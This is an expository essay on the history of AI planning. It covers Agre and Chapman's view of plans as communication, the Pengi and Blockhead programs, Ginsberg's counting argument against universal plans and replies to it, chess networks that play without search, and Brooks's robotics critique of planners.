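TRUCKER's routes list turns, because the driver can get from one turn to the next without help. Agre and Chapman argue that a planner for a dumb executive, by contrast, has to specify every detail, although nobody can write a complete plan for a realistic task. It also has to make decisions in advance that the executive could make better once it sees the actual situation.

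The standard reply was a hierarchy of subplans. The planner takes subplans from a library, each with a contract that specifies what must be true before it starts and what will be true when it finishes. For example, the contract for a subplan Pickup(A) could specify that the hand will hold A, so the planner doesn't have to consider how the fingers close. Human programmers manage large programs the same way.

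Agre and Chapman find three faults with it. The executive still cannot depart from the plan except by giving up. Writing subplans that fulfill their contracts in all circumstances is very hard. And small details that the contracts are supposed to hide can affect the large decisions. For example, someone who has to buy groceries and return a library book can usually do the errands in either order. If the groceries include ice cream and the day is hot, the library has to come first, but the top level of the plan includes neither detail.

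A system by James Firby partly meets the second complaint. As Marks and colleagues describe it, each of its units pursues one goal, has several methods for reaching it, and keeps trying until it can verify that one of them has worked. Such a unit can achieve its goal in many more situations than a fixed sequence of movements can. Agre and Chapman thought that most systems of this type resembled an executive with a library of plans that someone else had written. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that such libraries fail. They worked where engineers could foresee the main variations, and the effort of foreseeing them grew with the variety of the task.

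### Which block is A?

To execute Stack(A, B), a robot has to find A and B. The planner can treat the letters as names, but the plan doesn't specify which of the objects in front of the robot they refer to. Agre and Chapman remark that this would be easy if every object had a bar code. Without bar codes, it takes work to pick out your suitcase at an airport, your car in a parking lot or the right turn on a highway, and any piece of knowledge might help. You might recognize the suitcase by a scratch, or remember that you parked near the exit.

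A planning researcher can reply that finding A is a job for perception, and that a planner may assume a vision system that does it. Agre and Chapman think this assumption hides most of what using a plan involves. The user has to work out, at every moment, which part of the plan applies to the situation and how. If a separate system did all of this, the executive would be simple only because its designers had moved the work that requires intelligence into that system.

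McDermott nevertheless argues for keeping the names. A person can't send a robot to fetch something unless the two share a name for the place. Names also let the robot compare its plans. If one of its controllers is described only as "move aimlessly until the ambient light is bright", a travel planner cannot detect that this trip passes close to another and that the two could be merged. So a robot needs descriptions that stay fixed across situations, even though, as the objection shows, it also needs some way to connect them to what it sees.

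### Directions to the subway

Agre and Chapman wanted to drop the word "execution" and say instead that people and robots "use" plans. They trace the use of "execution" in AI mainly to Miller, Galanter and Pribram. Outside computing, people execute wills and orders, where an institution leaves little room for interpretation, and the word encouraged researchers to think of carrying out a plan in the same way. In Agre and Chapman's plan-as-communication view, using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. The user decides what to do by drawing on the plan and other resources, such as the arrangement of the equipment or a string tied around a finger, and decides again as the situation changes.

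A program can represent a course of action completely because each basic command always produces the same action. But an instruction in ordinary language means different things in different situations, and its author can omit whatever the reader can work out when following it. For Agre and Chapman, a plan is good enough to act on if a sensible agent can somehow use it to do what it describes.

Agre and Chapman's main example is a walk of about three blocks in Boston, from Agre's apartment to a subway station. The route is hard to describe without a map, but three people who did not know the area easily found the station from one sentence of directions.

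| Words in the directions | What the walkers had to supply |
|---|---|
| "left out the door" | It means the front door of the building. |
| "down to the end of the street" | "Down" does not mean downhill. They should keep going the way they are facing, unless slush or garbage makes the street a bad choice. |
| "cross straight over Essex" | No sign near the crossing identifies Essex Street. |
| "left up the hill" | The hill is another street, the Avenue de Lafayette, and the only hill in view. To reach it they first have to go right, around a fence. |
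| "take the first right" | A driveway and a parking lot come earlier and do not count, although cutting through the lot is quicker. |
| "it'll be on your left" | "It" is the subway station, which they have to recognize. |

The walkers reported that the missing street sign bothered them, but they all went the right way. Agre could write "the hill" because he could expect anyone who had followed the directions that far to see only one hill. An executive that ran the sentence as a program would fail at the fence, where the plan specifies a left turn but the walker has to turn right.

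The example shows that a plan can be adequate while leaving out most of the route. The words and the street together were enough for people who already knew how to walk through a city. But one short walk by three people is too little evidence to tell how often such directions succeed, and most people have been lost after hearing directions that seemed clear to the speaker. Agre and Chapman mention that experienced direction-givers allow for alleys, which confuse anyone counting turns.

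### "Turn left!"

Agre and Chapman also videotaped pairs of people playing arcade games. The players moved through a maze on a shared screen and fought off monsters. They were already good at such games, so they spoke little and briefly. Often one player would shout "Turn left!" and the other would not do so immediately.

Sometimes the doorway was still ahead, and a player who turned at once would have run into a wall. Sometimes the player turned right first, to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back. One player went past the turn to pick up a valuable energy pod and then came back. When there was no left turn but an obvious right one, the player might take it without comment, assuming that her partner had said the wrong word in haste. The speakers did not treat any of this as disobedience.

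During a game of Gauntlet, one player pointed at the screen and said "Don't go below that line", although the screen showed no line. The monsters head straight for the players, so anyone who went below the edge of a wall would let them stream around the corner. Later everyone went below the line, although nobody had withdrawn the instruction, because they all understood that it was time to attack those monsters.

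Agre and Chapman explain that so few words could be enough because the players interpreted each remark in light of what was on the screen at that moment. They could foresee what would happen if the listener obeyed and if she did not. Each could also count on the other to see the game in the same way. A player could understand a shout of "No!" as telling her to stop only because both players knew what she was doing and what the alternative was.

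One might object that if turning right can count as obeying "Turn left!", the instruction seems to exclude very little. The tapes provide some evidence against this objection, because speakers could shout again if their partners ignored them, and in these cases they did not. But judging whether a player followed an instruction still depends on the viewer's knowledge of the game, and Agre and Chapman report examples rather than counts. Their examples support the claim that skilled partners allow each other this freedom, but do not show how often it leads to mistakes.

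Agre and Chapman end with three proposals. The ability to make and use plans grows out of using language with other people while doing things together. Using one's own plan is much like using a plan that someone else has communicated. And plan use depends on countless shared assumptions about the world and the situation.

The directions and the games support the last proposal well. The first is a hypothesis about how children develop, and Agre and Chapman cite other researchers for it but offer no data of their own. The comparison with one's own plans fits a shopping list that you wrote last week and now have to decipher. It fits less well when you still remember why you made the plan, because you then know which departures would defeat its purpose, while Agre's walkers had only his words to go on.

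In 1988 Agre and Chapman said that many activities require plans, though Chapman later wrote that activity does not necessarily need plans or benefit from them. Pengi, their program for playing a video game without a plan, might need one if the game got harder. That plan could be in something like ordinary language, because Pengi was not as dumb as a program interpreter.

### A program that takes advice

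Chapman's doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), describes Sonja, a program that could use such language. Sonja plays a game called Amazon, in which a woman warrior explores a dungeon, picks up tools and fights monsters. It can play alone at the level of a competent beginner, and can also take advice from a person watching the game.

In Chapman's example, the adviser says "Go in and get the amulet". Three amulets are in view. The nearest is right beside the warrior but outside the room, and going in and coming out again to pick it up would not count as following the instruction. Sonja searches the scene, chooses one of the two amulets inside, and heads for the doorway. A ghost is in the way, and Sonja kills it with throwing stars before going on, although the adviser has not mentioned it.

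A demon also blocks the doorway, and Sonja is already shooting at it when the adviser adds "Use a knife". In this game a knife can force a lock or kill a monster. No locked door is in view, and killing the demon with stars would take three hits, so Sonja throws the knife at it. Sonja is then using two instructions at once, one to help carry out the other. It also rejects instructions that make no sense in the situation. Chapman concludes that a program in a changing world cannot treat instructions as subroutine calls, because it may have to do any amount of other work before it has carried one out.

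Sonja shows that a machine can take instructions from a person without executing them mechanically. Chapman admits that Sonja would have managed this scene without advice, and that advice is more useful when several actions look equally good. Sonja was also tested on short remarks made during play, whereas a plan is usually longer and comes before the situation it describes. Sonja could share its adviser's understanding because Amazon is small, and the program had routines for little besides ghosts, doorways and knives.

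### When the executive is a language model

A language model has a much wider stock of common knowledge to use in carrying out a plan. It has learned about hills, parking lots and missing street signs from its training text, without anyone having to program that information in, and it can take a plan in ordinary language. Of Agre and Chapman's four objections, only the complaint about detail depended entirely on the executive being dumb. The other three each keep some force.

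The complaint about detail also loses most of its force. A planner can write "book a room for the meeting" and leave the size of the room, the hour and the wording of the request to an executive that can work them out. But as Agre and Chapman themselves stated, the planner still needs some idea of what it can rely on the executive to fill in. If the two fill a gap differently, the mismatch may go unnoticed, as it did between the photocopier and the woman with the three-page document, whereas a mechanical executive would at least have stopped at the gap.

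To connect a plan to a situation, an executive needs knowledge, which a language model can supply, and access to the situation, which general knowledge cannot replace. An executive can know what hills are without knowing which hill is in front of it. How much this matters depends on the setting. A robot in a kitchen faces the full problem. On a computer, file names and web addresses serve the same purpose as Agre and Chapman's bar codes, so a model that works only there avoids much of the problem. It still faces the problem when it is told to update "the latest version" of a report and three files could fit that description.

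The world is just as unpredictable for a well-informed executive, but such an executive can better judge when a plan has stopped being sensible, which the dumb executive could not do. It can still judge only what it perceives. If it looks up only the facts its next step requires, it will miss the pen on the desk, however much it knows about pens. It also has to know the step's purpose. An executive told to "walk through the kitchen door" has no reason to stop at the desk, but one told to "get a pen from the kitchen" does. A plan for a capable executive should therefore include its purposes even where it leaves out the steps.

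The complexity results are about the planning problem and do not depend on the executive that carries out the plan. Bylander's theorem applies to anything that tries to solve every instance of the problem, including a language model. A capable executive can work from a sketch, so the planner no longer has to prove that each step will work. This helps when later decisions can make up for earlier ones, but not when a delivery truck has used its fuel on the first two stops and could have reached the third only by taking the stops in a different order. Some part of the system still has to look ahead for such conflicts, and in the worst case this is as hard as Chapman and Bylander proved.

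An executive capable of interpreting a plan can also misinterpret it, a risk that Agre and Chapman's players mostly avoided. It can wrongly decide that "left" was a slip for "right", or that a warning has expired, whereas a mechanical executive just performs the step or gives up. The Gauntlet players could safely let an instruction lapse without discussion because they were watching the same monsters and knew why it had been given. Someone who writes a plan but does not watch it being carried out has no such assurance, and may prefer to spell out a few steps that the executive must not reinterpret.

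## Pengi and the dispute over acting without a plan

Agre and Chapman proposed that agents act by improvising rather than by following plans. By improvising they meant deciding afresh at each moment what to do, and they built a program to show that this could work. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents the program, which plays a video game without a plan or an explicit model of the game's world. Chapman wrote most of the program, and *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) explains in detail how it works.

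### A penguin, some bees and a circuit

In the game Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a board scattered with ice cubes and bees. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking a cube into it, while the penguin can kill a bee only with a kicked cube. Kicked cubes slide horizontally or vertically. The bees drift toward the penguin and change direction at random every few seconds. A player who picks a bee and a cube and sticks rigidly to that plan will usually lose, because the bee flies off, another bee arrives, or something knocks the cube away. Dodging alone will not win either, since some attacks need preparation.

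Pengi has a visual system, a central system, and a few wires that stand for the joystick and the kick button. The central system consists of several hundred logic gates, each of which computes its output from its present inputs. Such a circuit has no memory, so it cannot store a plan, a map of the board or a count of the steps completed. At each tick of a clock, signals from the visual system pass through the gates and come out as commands that move the penguin or direct the visual system. The central system's nearest thing to memory is a set of delay lines that keep the visual system's results from the previous tick.

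The visual system follows Shimon Ullman's theory of human vision, in which people analyze a scene by combining basic operations, such as picking out the only red thing in view, into sequences that he called visual routines. Pengi has about twenty such operations and six markers, which are pointers to places in the image. A marker on a moving object moves with it. The central system can place a marker on a bee, or slide one across empty space until it meets an object. It can also test whether two marked objects are in line, or whether the space between them is free.

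A simple attack shows how the parts work together. Pengi keeps one marker on the penguin throughout the game and another on the bee that currently matters most. It moves a third among other moving objects in case one is more dangerous or easier to hit, and a fourth among nearby ice cubes until it finds a usable projectile. The cube must be stationary and have a clear path to the bee, and the bee must not be about to reach it before the penguin does. If the penguin is out of line with this cube, it moves into line. If it is in line but some distance away, it runs toward the cube. If it is next to the cube, it kicks.

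Someone watching would see three steps in a fixed order, but the circuit contains no list of them. Each action makes its own condition false and the next condition true. The order comes from the game, because a penguin cannot be next to a cube before reaching it.

All these tests run in parallel, so two groups of gates can need the same visual operation on the same tick for different purposes. Agre reports that settling these conflicts was the hardest part of building the central system. He and Chapman wired in priorities, and where that became too complicated they gave Pengi a second copy of the operation.

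### The bee I am attacking

A conventional program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and record its location. Pengi instead represents things like "the bee I am attacking", which Agre and Chapman called deictic representation. It picks out a thing by its relation to the agent ("I") and its part in what the agent is doing ("attacking"), so different bees can fill the same role at different times. The phrase is only the designers' label for a wire, and a marker that follows the bee across the screen connects that wire to the bee.

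This partly answers the question of how an executive finds block A. Pengi doesn't need to match a letter to an object, because it refers to each object through a marker already on it. The approach also keeps the circuit small, because the wiring for attacking "the bee I am attacking" works for every bee, and Pengi needs no machinery for applying a general rule to each named bee in turn.

The drawback is that an agent can fail to notice that one object has two roles. Agre once used his coffee mug as a paperweight at an outdoor café. When he later picked it up to drink, his newspaper began to blow away. He had treated the mug as "the cup I am drinking from" without connecting it to the thing holding down the paper.

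People also asked Agre what Pengi would do about one especially dangerous bee that looked identical to the others. He replied that human players can hardly keep track of such a bee either, and that people usually manage by marking an object or keeping it in a special place. He agreed that names are sometimes useful, but regarded them as part of natural language, which Pengi did not have. That is a reasonable answer for a program that plays alone, but it does not answer McDermott, who wanted names because a person has to be able to tell a robot where to go.

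### Two reasons for the same kick

Pengi's best trick uses two ice cubes. Suppose that no cube is in line with the bee. There is, however, a cube that would slide to the right if the penguin kicked it, hit another cube, and stop directly above the bee. A planner would produce a plan with four steps:

1. Go to the left side of the first cube.
2. Kick it to the right.
3. Go to the top of the same cube.
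4. Kick it down at the bee.

Pengi may well perform the same four actions, but Agre and Chapman ask why each system would take the fourth. The executive kicks because its program counter, which marks the current line of the plan, has reached four. Pengi kicks because its visual system registers that the penguin is next to a cube and that the cube is in line with a bee, with nothing between them. How the cube got there does not affect the circuit's output.

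The difference between Pengi and the executive shows when something interferes. If a bee had knocked the cube into place, Pengi would make the same kick without having taken the earlier steps, but the executive would have no plan that included the kick. If the target flies away after the third step, the condition for Pengi's kick no longer holds. A good executive would also detect this by monitoring the plan's conditions, but it could still fail to use a lucky opportunity like the pen on the desk. Pengi regularly drops an attack for a better opportunity and may return to it afterward.

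The second step is harder to explain this way, because kicking the cube to the right does not hurt any bee. A planner would choose it by simulating the whole sequence. Pengi uses its markers to check that the paths are clear and that the other cube is in position to stop the first one. Agre and Chapman call this visualization. It predicts what will happen, but Pengi does not need to work this out from the rules of the game, because its builders knew that this arrangement of cubes could lead to a kill and wired the circuit to respond to it.

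A defender of planning can therefore say that Chapman did the planning when he designed the circuit. Agre agrees that the design drew on ideas about what tends to happen next in the game, but he refuses to call the circuit a plan because a word that broad would no longer distinguish anything. The example shows that a machine can produce an orderly sequence of actions aimed at a later result without storing the sequence, but it leaves open how much foresight someone had to build into the machine.

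Many readers described Pengi as "reactive", which Chapman (1989) called a misapprehension in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. In the simplest kind of reactive system, the same sensor readings always produce the same response. Pengi can respond differently to identical screens because its markers may be on different objects. This gives it a little inertia, so a second bee can come up behind the penguin and sting it while the markers are in use for another attack. Agre often lost this way himself. Agre and Chapman also objected to Firby's claim that they thought complex activity needs no anticipation of the future. They wrote that improvisation can involve ideas about what might happen next.

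### What Pengi could not do

Pengi played a little better than Agre, who called himself a beginner, and it sometimes won. Chapman was an expert, and some of his play was too subtle for him and Agre to describe, let alone build into the program. The circuit was only partly finished, and Pengi regularly did silly things in situations the circuit did not cover. Its vision was also simulated. The program read the positions of the bees and cubes from the game's data, so it never had to find them in an image.

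Chapman thought the best criticisms were that Pengi was specific to one game, did not improve with practice, and failed to recognize some kinds of novel situation. Agre added that it could adjust only slightly if the bees changed their behavior, because it could not form new representations. Pengi always had the whole board in view, so it never had to remember anything out of view. Agre wrote that its skill at Pengo "certainly proves nothing about making breakfast". He and Chapman offered Pengi as an illustration of ideas they had reached by watching everyday activity.

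Chapman concluded that Pengi's design was good for getting around in the world and bad for solving problems, while planners had the opposite strengths. He did not think combining the two would help, because planning as it was then understood required too much computation and reactive systems were too shortsighted.

### Counting the universal plans

Matthew Ginsberg, a researcher at Stanford, made the main attack on this kind of system. His chief target was Marcel Schoppers, who had coined the term "universal plan" in 1987. Schoppers's *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989) describes plans that prescribe a reaction for each situation that might occur, instead of committing the agent to one course of events. Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* defines a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions. The agent must be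 able to execute a primitive action immediately, so an entry such as "think about it" does not count. Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that always supplies an action but sometimes a poor one.

He then asked how large a circuit such a function needs. Suppose that an agent has n sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1, and that every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2^n situations. If the agent has a primitive actions and can take any combination of them, it has 2^a possible responses to each situation. The number of universal plans is therefore

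(2^a)^(2^n).

With two sensors and one action, for example, there are four situations. The agent either acts or does not act in each, which gives 16 universal plans.

The next step is to count the circuits that could represent these functions. Each gate has two inputs and one output. It can receive four combinations of inputs and must give 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 types of gate. A circuit of g gates has 2g gate inputs, plus one input for each of the a actions. Each of these 2g + a inputs can come from any of the g gates or the n sensors. There are therefore at most

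16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of g gates. A circuit computes only one function, so if there are fewer circuits than universal plans, some universal plans must need more gates.

Take 20 sensors and one action. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, situations, and so 2^1,048,576 universal plans. To find the number of gates at which there are as many circuits as plans, take logarithms to base 2 and solve

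4g + (2g + 1) × log₂(g + 20) = 1,048,576.

Nearly all universal plans for 20 sensors need about 31,000 gates or more. Even circuits with 30,000 gates can represent fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the functions. The same calculation for other numbers of sensors shows how fast the requirement grows.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates that a typical universal plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 62 |
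| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 20 million |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about 15 billion |

An engineer could easily build a circuit of 31,000 gates. But every ten additional sensors multiply the number of gates by 500 or more, and even a small camera has thousands of pixels. Making the actions less precise does not help, because the figures in the table are already for an agent that decides only whether to act.

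### Fruitcake, chess and a baby

The calculation is correct, but it applies to nearly all functions, and an agent needs only one, which might be unusually simple. Ginsberg acknowledged this possibility and used examples to argue that his opponents were not justified in assuming it.

One example is the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9!, or 362,880, ways, and the agent needs an action for each. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey and STRIPS, built a universal plan for this task, but he gave the agent sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. Ginsberg found it hardly surprising that the rest was easy, since any task is easy if the sensors report the answer.

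In chess, a player may plan to attack the queen, force it to a certain square, and then checkmate. If the opponent leaves the queen where it is, the player can take it and work out the rest later. By contrast, a universal plan has to contain a reply to every possible move in advance. Ginsberg also argued that moving one piece by a single square can change the best move completely. If neighboring positions need unrelated moves, a few rules cannot cover them, and he saw no reason to think that a reasonable number of gates would be enough.

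His last example came from Schoppers, who had imagined a baby wandering among the blocks and moving them. Ginsberg pictured himself putting down a block, fetching another, and finding that the baby had moved the first. After this happened twice, he might carry both blocks together, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The right action can therefore depend on many details that have nothing to do with blocks, including where the baby is and even whose baby it is.

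These examples make the task look complicated, but they do not show that the required function is close to arbitrary. Ginsberg's remarks about the baby take only a few sentences, which suggests that the function has structure. He also saw that his proof might apply to planners, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He replied that people solve such problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a program might do the same as long as the world behaves predictably. Chapman focused on this condition because he, too, needed only a predictable world.

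### Blockhead

Chapman replied that the count applies to any function with many inputs, so it would also show that vision is impossible, because an image has many pixels, or that a business cannot process its records. Programs handle both tasks because the tasks have structure. Most possible inputs never occur, and the rest fall into groups whose members need the same treatment.

He also pointed out that a universal plan responds only to the current sensor readings, while Pengi's markers carry information from one moment to the next. John Tsotsos had shown that vision without such state could need a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and that a little state reduces this to linear growth. State lets a machine reuse a small circuit on different parts of a task. But state alone does not answer the counting argument, because if the right response to each of a trillion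 situations were arbitrary, a machine with memory would still have to store all trillion responses. Chapman's argument therefore depends mainly on structure in the responses, and state is one way to use that structure.

To show what he meant, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It builds a copy of the rightmost stack of blocks in view, whatever that stack spells. He ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10^56, possible arrangements. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, and its central circuit has 152 gates.

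Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of blocks, needs five markers and one action, which puts one thing on another. It can move a marker to the position of another marker, move it a set distance, or make it jump across empty space to the next object. It can also place a marker on something with a given property, such as a block with the letter E.

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down until it reaches the table, and moves it back up one block. The marker then jumps to the right until there is nothing further, which leaves it on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
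2. It reads that block's letter and puts another marker on a block with the same letter.
3. It moves a third marker up from there to find the top of whatever is piled on this block. If anything is on top, Blockhead puts it on the table and checks again.
4. When the block is clear, Blockhead puts it in place. A fourth marker, which rests on the table throughout, shows where to put unwanted blocks, and a fifth keeps track of the top of the new stack.
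5. It moves the first marker up one block. If the marker is now in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise Blockhead repeats the procedure for the next letter.

Blockhead does not distinguish between most of the 10^56 arrangements. When it clears a block, it moves all the blocks on top to the table, regardless of which blocks they are or what letters they have. A program with a full model of the scene would record each of these arrangements as a separate state. Chapman concluded that the model had made the problem look hard.

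The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which has to search the scene for an E and was simulated here too, with direct access to the data about the blocks. One could object to leaving it out of the count, but its operations are much more general than Nilsson's sensors. Finding a marked object and following a pile to its top are useful in many tasks, and no visual operation indicates which block to move next. Chapman admitted that reading letters in one step was unrealistic, but noted that colors would work just as well.

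The fruitcake example therefore fails as evidence for Ginsberg, because a large number of situations does not imply a large circuit. Blockhead does, however, confirm his claim that an agent must look, think and only then leap, since it makes many marker movements before each movement of a block. This is computation at run time, even though it involves no simulated futures. The task is also easy, because Blockhead can always clear a block by putting things on the table. Nothing it does can make the goal unreachable, whereas a careless move in chess can lose the game.

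### Universal plans as stored answers

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, presented universal plans as caches, which are stores of answers worked out in advance. A cache takes up space but saves time when the agent has to respond. Schoppers thought both extremes of this trade-off were undesirable, but he defended using more space than Ginsberg would allow.

The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. In his original article, Ginsberg had accepted that an agent could plan in advance for all reasonably likely contingencies, and objected only to doing so for every situation. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished "pure" reactive plans, which specify an action for all situations, from caching plans, which cover some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Nilsson had already proposed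 a caching plan in which one possible entry was to call the planner. Ginsberg did not dispute that this would work, but he doubted that looking up stored plans was a major problem. The hard part, in his view, was deciding what to do when no stored plan applied.

Nobody had yet shown how large Schoppers's plans were. Agre had praised the idea of describing an agent's possible interactions with its environment, but expected plans based on lists of states to become unwieldy. Schoppers (1994) replied in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* with a calculation for the blocks world. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but his universal plans grow only in proportion to N^3. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million, while N^3 is 729.

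The saving came from variables that the agent fills in during action. A rule about "the block on top of the one I need" covers every arrangement in which some block is there. This is close to deictic representation, although Agre argued that a variable connects two items inside a machine, whereas a marker connects the agent to a thing in the world. Variables and markers have a similar effect on the size of the circuit, because both treat situations as the same when they differ only in which object fills a role.

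### Small, fast and complete

These results show that some universal plans are small, but later work in complexity theory gives strong reason to think that not every task with simple rules has a small one. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström proved that universal plans cannot meet three requirements together for every planning problem, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The plans must be small, choose each action quickly, and always reach the goal when it is reachable. "Small" and "quickly" mean that the plan's size and the time it takes to choose an action grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

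Jonsson and Bäckström's proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to satisfy every clause by choosing values for the variables. No known method solves all such puzzles quickly. Jonsson and Bäckström turned them into planning problems. Some actions permanently set a variable to true or false. Others mark a clause as satisfied once one of its variables has a value that satisfies it, and the goal is to have every clause marked.

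All puzzles with n variables share the same actions and the same goal. They differ only in the starting situation, where the clauses missing from the puzzle are already marked. A single universal plan for each n would therefore solve every puzzle of that size, in at most 8n^3 + 2n steps. If these plans were small and fast, they would give a quick way to solve 3SAT, using one stored plan for each n. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had shown that this would make a hierarchy of complexity classes collapse, which most theorists do not believe happens.

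This result is narrower than Ginsberg's count, but it is a stronger objection to Chapman's reply. Ginsberg's typical universal plan has no structure and therefore no short description. The universal plan for 3SAT does have a short description, since the rules fit in a paragraph and a small planner can follow them, but it almost certainly has no circuit that is both small and fast. So pointing out that real tasks are structured does not answer the objection, because the structure must also let an agent find the right action quickly.

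Either limit is easy to meet alone. An enormous table, arranged as a tree of yes-or-no questions, can supply every action quickly, and a small program can do the same slowly, by planning from scratch at every moment and taking only the first step of each plan. The small program's planner must always find a shortest plan. Suppose that an agent wants to open a door and the light is on. Its planner returns "turn off the light, then open the door". The agent turns off the light and plans again, and the planner now returns "turn on the light, then open the door". Either plan would work if carried out, but an agent that replans after every step can flip the switch forever. Jonsson and Bäckström give an abstract version of this example, which shows an advantage of sticking to a plan.

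They warned against reading their results too negatively, since universal plans might still be much better than classical planners in rapidly changing environments, and many useful problems may have small and fast ones. For instance, Bart Selman had shown that, if a similar conjecture holds, small universal plans cannot always find the shortest sequence of moves in the blocks world, but Blockhead does not try to find it, so this result does not affect it. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström later showed in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that random choices allow small and fast universal plans for a restricted class of problems, although planning in that class is as hard as planning in general. These plans choose each action quickly, but the agent may still need a great many actions. In their experiments, neither the randomized planner nor a conventional one was consistently faster.

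### Chess without search

Researchers could later test Ginsberg's chess example. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a neural network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, had scored the legal moves in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. The network estimates how good each legal move is and plays the one it rates highest, without searching through possible replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. A few months later, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers reported matching this strength with about a thirtieth of the computation.

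Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, and a circuit that made an arbitrary yes-or-no decision for each would need more than 10^40 gates. The parameters of the 2024 network fit into a few gigabytes at most, which suggests how far chess is from an arbitrary function. A small change in a position can change the best move, as Ginsberg argued, but he was wrong to infer that no circuit of reasonable size could play well. Positions have enough in common for a network to learn from some of them how to play in others it has never encountered.

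The network does not refute everything he wrote. His objection about size applied only to exact universal plans, and the network is an approximate one, since it makes mistakes. He also argued that approximate plans suit tasks like steering a body or playing a video game but would be too restrictive for tasks that call for thought. The network's strong chess without search counts against that last claim. But Stockfish did an enormous amount of search to produce the training examples, so the network fits Schoppers's description of a cache, with the planning done beforehand. We also cannot tell from its playing strength whether it looks ahead internally.

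The network is weak in won positions. When several moves all lead to a near-certain win, it scores them almost equally. It has no record of its earlier moves, so it can start on one way of winning, switch to another, and let the game drift toward a draw, much like the agent with the light switch. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish rated all five as more than 99 percent likely to win. For those positions, they had in effect added the entry Nilsson proposed, which was to call the planner.

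## Brooks's case against planners in robots

Rodney Brooks wanted to settle the dispute over planning by building robots, which he had been doing at MIT since late 1984. His working paper *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next* (1987) replied to Drew McDermott, who had asked whether sensors were good enough yet to study how a robot should monitor the execution of its plans. McDermott had described three answers. "Theists" thought the problem was ready for research, and "agnostics" wanted to wait for better sensors. "Atheists" thought the idea of executing a plan was misguided, because controlling a robot means connecting its sensors to its motors with a program. Brooks called himself an atheist. He wrote that roboticists, unlike people arguing about religion, could run a test. Each side could build robots in its own way and try them in real environments, and one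 side would have to admit it was wrong.

Brooks argued that the robots had to be physical because the designer of a simulation decides what the perception system will deliver, usually the identity and location of every object. He knew of no vision system that could deliver this except under tightly controlled conditions. His objection also applies to Pengi, whose vision was simulated.

### From motor currents up to errands

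Brooks thought that researchers had taken the division between planning and execution from their intuitions about how they themselves act, and he told two stories to show how such intuitions go wrong. In one, a boy who has never seen a computer reads a book on the programming language FORTRAN and concludes that the machine must contain a separate slot for every possible variable name, about 1.6 billion for six-character names alone. In the other, neuroscientists probe a computer's wiring for the areas that compile, link and load programs, and mostly find noise. Both times, people studying a system from outside infer parts it doesn't have. The stories don't show that the division between planning and execution is such a mistake, and Brooks claimed only that it might be.

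Brooks's main argument is about the levels at which a robot's actions can be planned. Suppose a robot has to cross a room. A traditional planner ignores the room's shape and produces a step such as MOVE from A to B. In a simulation the step just happens, but roboticists who had to make a real machine move often wrote a second planner, which used a floor plan to find a path without collisions. Some wrote a third, which used a model of the vehicle's mechanics to decide how to accelerate the motors. Below that, every system Brooks knew of used an ordinary program to turn commands into motor signals, though one could imagine a planner there too, reasoning about the currents in the drive circuits.

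Brooks concluded that a planner is just what programmers call an abstraction barrier, a boundary that lets the parts of a system above it issue commands without dealing with how the parts below carry them out. Below any such barrier, a designer can put either another planner or a program that "does the right thing", and the task itself doesn't determine which.

He then described two cases in which roboticists had done better by taking planners out. Early industrial arms worked by position control, in which a program sends the hand to a series of exact locations. This requires a precise model of both the arm and its surroundings. Picking up a load changes how the arm moves, so manufacturers kept making arms heavier relative to their loads, until ratios of 100 to 1 were almost normal. With force control, the program instead specifies how hard the arm should push. To put a peg in a tight hole,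 the arm tilts the peg and presses so that it slides across the surface. The peg's lowest corner drops into the hole and the peg slides down, without any program having to calculate where it is.

The other case was running. Most builders of walking machines had planned where and when to move each foot. Marc Raibert built a one-legged hopping machine, and later machines with two and four legs, whose controllers handled the height of the hop, the forward speed and the tilt of the body separately. The controllers did not compute in advance where in the room a foot would land.

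Brooks had also replaced MOVE from A to B with parallel processes, one pushing his robot toward B while others steered it around obstacles. He inferred that a robot could do without the planners that normally sit below the traditional one, and asked, "Why stop there?" Designers could give a robot many processes, each ready to act when its sensors detected suitable circumstances, with others available if the main one was not triggered. As designers found more of these processes, they would leave less to the planner, until they no longer needed one.

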